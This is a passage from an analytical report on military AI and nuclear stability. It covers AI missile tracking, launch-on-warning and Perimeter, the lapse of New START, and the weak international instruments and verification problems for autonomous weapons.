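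The Chinese case is therefore weaker evidence than the Russian one for the last step of the causal claim. China has armed quickly during a rivalry, plausibly because it fears for its retaliatory force. But no Chinese leader has publicly tied the silos to American interceptors, and no available document shows that Chinese leaders misjudged how well those interceptors work.

The build-up could still cause misjudgement. China's DF-26 missile, which has a range of about 4,000 km, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If China prepared to fire a conventionally armed DF-26 at an American base, the United States might mistake the preparations for the start of a nuclear attack. The silos could also prompt an American response. The United States would need 640 warheads to aim two at each of the 320 desert silos, whether or not they held missiles.

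### Using AI to find hidden missiles

Nuclear powers put missiles on trucks and submarines so that an enemy can't find them and destroy them first. AI could weaken this protection by searching far more data than analysts can. Horowitz describes how drones could watch for missile trucks while software combined their video with satellite images and intercepted signals in near real time. At sea, a country could place sensors in the narrow waters that submarines pass through, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The US Office of Naval Research has tried to train software to track objects at sea better than people do.

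The idea is older than current AI. In the late 1980s an American research project tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for crewed B-2 bombers to attack the Soviet Union's mobile missiles, but the software of the time was not good enough. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on finding such missiles. It warns that states may build more nuclear weapons to make up for their missiles being easier to find, as state A did in the example with 300 warheads.

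Geist and Lohn mainly argue that a tracking system can do this damage even if it does not work, because a rival only has to believe that it might. They suggest that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than an effective one, and compare it to missile defence, which has fuelled arms races without being able to stop a large attack. A tracking system may also threaten states other than its intended target. The United States wants to find the mobile missiles of smaller powers such as North Korea, but Russia and China fear that it could later use the same technology to find theirs.

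### Why finding a missile is only part of the problem

A truck can drive away while a weapon is in the air. If it can move at 30 km/h in any direction, after ten minutes it could be anywhere within 5 km of where it started, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the radius is 15 km and the area is nine times as large. Better image recognition doesn't make a missile arrive sooner, so the attacker needs to keep watching the truck and steer the weapon during its flight, fire from close by, or use a great many warheads.

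In RAND's model, covering one truck with submarine-launched missiles that have a flight time of ten minutes would take three warheads of 475 kilotons or five of 100 kilotons. A hundred trucks would therefore require at least 300 warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles per truck would be enough if fired from nearby, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might be enough. A threat to use conventional weapons would be easier to believe, which is why Geist and Lohn consider it especially destabilising. But the attacker would have to move those weapons close to the trucks first, and the other side would probably notice.

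The attacker also has to destroy almost all the trucks at once. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 trucks, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.6%. For an even chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.3% chance against each one. Horowitz adds that the defender would be hiding and moving its missiles in a crisis, so the attacker could hardly count on such odds.

Missile defence weakens this objection. With a 95% success rate, five of the 100 trucks would survive on average, and if each carried one warhead, 44 interceptors might stop them all. A state therefore has more to fear from tracking and missile defence together than from either alone, although both would have to work well on the same day, and neither side could fully rehearse this.

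Software can also be fooled. At one of the RAND workshops, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could make retaliatory forces trackable. A second group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, disagreed because small changes to an image can make a recognition system mislabel it. A state that trusted its decoys to fool an enemy's AI might feel safe enough not to build more missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even an AI much more intelligent than people would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report his view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but reply that states could become quick to fire in a crisis even if their fear of a first strike were unjustified.

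Submarines seem safer still. Horowitz notes that small underwater drones have little power and can't easily transmit data through water. Watching even a narrow passage would take very many sensors, and progress would depend on batteries and electronics as much as on software. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI will threaten second-strike forces, and faster progress in several technologies at once could make current doubts outdated.

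No nuclear-armed state appears to have officially attributed an increase in its nuclear forces to a rival's AI. Putin cited missile defence as a reason, and China says almost nothing about its silos. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China seemed to believe the United States wanted to use AI against their retaliatory forces, but this was their own reading of the two countries' concerns. The claim that AI will make states build more warheads currently rests on the arithmetic, the comparison with missile defence and experts' expectations.

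### Firing sooner, or automatically

If a state doubts that its missiles would survive an attack, its first response may be to plan to launch them sooner rather than to build more. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards a policy of launching on warning, before incoming missiles hit. Its evidence is that China's new silos hold solid-fuelled missiles, which can launch quickly, that China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and that its missile force practises responding to warnings. In an exercise in November 2021, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would hit it in five minutes. Its commander ordered it to launch its missiles on the spot instead of taking shelter, though the report of the exercise did not say whether the battalion had a nuclear role.

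Kristensen and colleagues are less sure, because the same preparations would help China disperse its missiles in a crisis and fire them quickly after an attack. Most Chinese warheads are stored away from the missiles, and only about 34 may be mounted in normal times. China can't launch a missile on warning if its warhead isn't mounted. The United States and Russia have the same kind of silos and early-warning satellites and call the arrangement stabilising, so it would be odd for them to treat a similar arrangement in China as proof of aggression.

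In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave an order to retaliate. They considered a fully automatic version, known as the Dead Hand, which would have launched surviving missiles if it detected an attack and could not reach the leadership. They reportedly rejected it for a version that left the decision to launch with people. In most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass the authority to launch to commanders in the field and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

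Perimeter may have made false alarms less dangerous, because leaders have less reason to fire on the first warning if they are confident that their country would retaliate even after they were killed. But if the system's sensors had mistaken something else for nuclear explosions while communications were down, a few officers with almost no information would have had to decide whether to launch a nuclear strike.

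Perimeter did not use machine learning when the Soviet Union built it, although Russian media have since said that it still exists and uses some kind of AI. Modern software could combine more kinds of evidence of an attack, but there would still be no data from real attacks to train it on. Several governments have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues, like Horowitz, expect automatic systems to appeal most to weaker states. Nuclear-armed drones could also appeal to these states. Horowitz notes that a country with few submarines might feel safer with uncrewed ones that stay at sea for months, and might then want fewer warheads. But an uncrewed submarine would have nobody aboard to recognise a mistaken order.

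### After New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, lapsed in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China never belonged to the treaty, so the lapse did not change how many weapons it could build. *Nuclear Arsenal of China*, a page on the website GlobalMilitary, nonetheless presents the lapse as one reason why China faces no outside limit on its arsenal.

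The lapse removed the legal ceiling for the United States and Russia. Both have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could, so either can expand faster than China, which had to build silos first. Adding one stored warhead to each of 200 missiles would deploy 200 more warheads without building any missiles. The United States might do this in response to China's silos, and Russia might follow because it counts American warheads regardless of their intended target.

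Most of the loss in what the United States and Russia know about each other's nuclear forces came before the New START treaty ended. The two countries stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Inspections had let each side check how many warheads a particular missile carried. Satellites can photograph new silos, but their images don't show how many warheads are on a missile inside a silo.

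## Agreements meant to slow or limit deployment

New START has lapsed, and no treaty deals specifically with military AI. Governments have produced weaker measures, such as a Pentagon directive, voluntary declarations and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Testing rules might keep rival states from deploying weapons too early, and better communication might prevent misjudgement when a weapon fails.

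### Whether rivals have held back weapons before

In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The convention is a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The United States had been developing lasers that could cause permanent blindness, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale. Both countries eventually accepted the ban, and armies have not adopted such weapons as standard equipment. But the two countries gave up little, because a rifle can already disable an enemy soldier, and lasers for measuring distance stayed legal.

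The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better example of states limiting a weapon they wanted, and satellites could monitor the sites it limited. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) also cites apparent tacit restraint during the Cold War on anti-satellite weapons and on neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation.

The record from the early twentieth century is worse. CNAS notes that governments often foresaw which technologies would be dangerous but wrote rules that did not fit the weapons as they developed, and that restraint frequently collapsed in war. In 1899, for example, European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas. When Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, it could claim that it had kept to the wording because the gas came from cylinders, not projectiles.

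In all these cases, governments objected to what a weapon would do if it worked. The agreements are precedents for banning or limiting weapons, but none made rivals wait until both sides had found out how a weapon might fail, and there are hardly any precedents for that kind of delay.

The current instruments on military AI come closer to that aim, since several of them mention testing. None lets one state inspect another's systems.

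| Instrument | What it asks for | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Human judgement, realistic testing and senior approval for some autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, for its own forces |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Testing, training and a way to switch systems off | More than 50 states, including the United States but not China or Russia |
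| Declaration of the A Coruña summit (February 2026) | Twenty principles, including human responsibility and testing | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China |
| UN expert text (September 2026) | A definition of lethal autonomous weapons and elements of possible rules | The convention's 128 members, as a basis for further talks |
| Statement by Biden and Xi (November 2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China |
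| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Talks on risks and a channel for reporting incidents | The United States and China |

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, so a person might approve each target or only decide where and when to switch the weapon on.

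Under the directive, some weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast attacks are exempt, which would probably include the Patriot missile system. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, which is when pressure to field a weapon early is likely to be greatest.

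The Pentagon checks its own compliance and does not routinely publish the reviews, so rivals cannot tell how strict they are. The directive is also department policy, not law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it.

In a June 2026 memo, the White House ordered an update to the rule to account for AI's new capabilities. It also told the military to adopt AI faster, so the update could loosen or tighten the rule. No revised text appears to have been made public by late November.

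In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not announce the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, cites a new chapter describing a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor it. The chapter also says the United States "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future wars and adversaries' advances in AI.

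This is unusually direct evidence that fear of a rival can weaken a limit on autonomy, although it concerns weapons the Pentagon might adopt later. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which could be true of its current systems. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines for decisions made with AI but does not include them. In September, Hegseth announced a new command to speed the adoption of autonomous systems, though MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it will not exist for about another year.

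### Voluntary declarations

The Political Declaration addresses premature deployment more directly than the other international texts. It calls on states to test military AI throughout its life, train users to resist automation bias, and make sure they can detect and stop unintended behaviour. But each state chooses its own tests and doesn't report the results to anyone. The first version, which the United States published in February 2023, also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version that November left this out.

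International summits on responsible military AI have lost the support of the two leading powers, the United States and China. Both backed a short call to action in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the final document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed the one in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Growing rivalry may not be the only reason, since the texts had also become more detailed.

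At the 2026 summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain from mutual restraint but fears being the only one to show it. The declaration did little to solve this problem, because signatories learned nothing from it about what their rivals were testing.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for 13 years. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked them to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on weapons that work without human control or cannot comply with the laws of war.

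A group of government experts made some progress in September 2026 by agreeing on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The definition had been one of the main disputes, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. But the experts left open whether any rules based on their text would be legally binding.

That question dominated the convention's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Delegates argued for hours over a few words,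 and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

The members agreed to continue work for two years without promising that the result would be binding. The conference's Swiss chairman called the agreement an important achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wants new law called it "disappointing, but it could have been much worse". The agreement does not stop states from fielding autonomous weapons during those two years.

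Existing law still applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who uses a poorly tested weapon could easily break these rules. But the rules do not specify how many trials are enough, and a protocol on autonomous weapons could help fill that gap.

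### Confidence-building measures

States that cannot agree to limit their weapons can still make accidental conflict less likely through confidence-building measures. These are steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust, usually by sharing information, giving notice of activities or allowing others to monitor them.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted how American and Soviet warships could operate near each other. The two navies had often harassed each other's ships, and in May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and signal their manoeuvres, and it banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy also gave advance warning of exercises that might endanger shipping, and officers from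 both sides met regularly to discuss incidents.

Neither navy gave up a ship or revealed how its weapons worked. The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship was aiming its guns. Dangerous encounters became less common, though better relations between the two governments probably helped. Even so, in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

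A similar agreement could set how far uncrewed ships and aircraft must stay from crewed ones. Other countries could check compliance by measuring the distance, without access to the vehicles' software. It would be harder to work out why a drone had come too close, because the cause could be an order, a fault or hostile interference, and there would be no crew aboard to question.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

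The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a confidence-building measure. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments, they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", while China called it AI. Neither government's text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

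The next exchange was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi Jinping were to meet. It is unclear whether a separate formal session took place.

A channel helps only if the state that makes an error notices the error. A channel might not have helped in the case of the Chinese cargo ship that American forces nearly boarded, because commanders did not know at first that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The warning also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about the scientific rocket that caused the 1995 alarm, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

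Even so, a direct channel is inexpensive and reveals little. If a drone struck a rival's ship by mistake, an early admission would at least give the rival another explanation to consider before it retaliated.

### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, but Russia did not join them. These pledges cover only the final decision. They still allow software to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, so Danzig's doubts about a human "in the loop" apply to them too.

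No outside body checks these pledges, and a rival could hardly check them without access to the most secret parts of a nuclear command system. They may be most useful inside governments, where an official can cite a president's promise when opposing a proposal to automate more of the process.

Trump and Xi may have extended the idea to other weapons in November 2026. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any military decision made with AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

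These versions differ a great deal in practice. Under the narrower one, a president could order a bombing campaign and let software choose every target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which would make such limits hard to write.

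On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control has relied heavily on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an example from the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but carried three warheads instead of one. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons coming from the warheads without revealing how the warheads were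 built.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers can partly reconstruct how a neural network reaches its answers, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept as proof. Inspectors therefore could not examine a targeting program and certify that it would never mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

Inspectors would struggle to verify even a simple rule, such as a requirement that an operator approve every strike. Suppose a state owns 1,000 drones and has secretly changed the software on 100 of them so that they can attack without approval. If inspectors could recognise the change, checking 50 drones at random would give them more than a 99% chance of finding at least one altered drone. But a state that can install the change in an hour can wait until the inspectors have gone, so a software inspection may be out of date the next day.

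Private companies develop much of this technology, and it changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. Even a state that follows the rules also has a reason to refuse a full inspection, because the code showing that a drone waits for approval may reveal how to jam the drone or hide from it.

### What states could check instead

One answer is to share test methods without sharing designs. Two militaries could agree that any system for identifying vehicles should be tested against fog, camouflage, ambulances and deliberately outdated records. Each could then run the tests on its own equipment without showing the other its code or results. Bessent expects a similar exchange from the US-China dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two countries will share best practices for testing advanced models before release.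 He did not say whether this would include military systems.

Sharing test methods could make accidents less likely even if the states don't trust each other, because each wants its own weapons to work. In the race models, learning that a rival is close behind can make a state less careful, which is another reason to prefer sharing methods to disclosing strength. A government might still worry that good test methods would help its rival build better weapons. A state that fears a hasty rival would also still have to take the rival's word that it had used the methods.

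States could reduce this problem with a digital fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from a program and that changes if anyone alters the program. A state could register the fingerprint of the version it tested and later let inspectors confirm that a weapon carries the same version, without showing them the code. But the inspectors would need to trust the device that calculates the number, and the state could still change the software after the inspection. A matching fingerprint also would not show that the software is safe.

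Rules about hardware and visible behaviour are easier to enforce than rules about software. Enforcing a ban on nuclear-armed drones, for instance, would not require inspecting their software, but Russia would have to give up its Poseidon underwater drone.

### Whether only careful states would comply

Critics of such agreements argue that responsible governments would slow down while reckless ones carried on. The strongest evidence for this is the Soviet Union's huge biological programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspections. But agreements have a better record where rivals could watch each other. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

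The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had even closer checks. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, including whole classes of useful weapons. But the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

These cases suggest that even hostile states comply for long periods when violations are likely to be detected. They do not prove that inspections cause compliance, because a state that plans to cheat usually refuses inspections. Either way, the comparison is discouraging for military AI, because nobody yet has a reliable way to detect violations.

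Treaties without the main military powers can also lose members that feel threatened by a state outside the treaty. In the 1990s, states frustrated with the conventional weapons convention negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had complied for years, gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia.

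Some observers now propose moving the talks on autonomous weapons outside the convention in the same way, which would remove the Russian and American veto but probably leave both countries out. Such a treaty could still attract states that have a use for the weapons. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were willing to accept binding rules, even though it was fighting a war in which both sides used self-steering drones.

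The objection that a rival may not comply is weaker against rules on testing than against bans, which leave a compliant state without the weapon even if its rival keeps it. Proper testing delays a weapon but makes it less likely to shoot down the state's own aircraft, and the state keeps that benefit even if its rival tests nothing.
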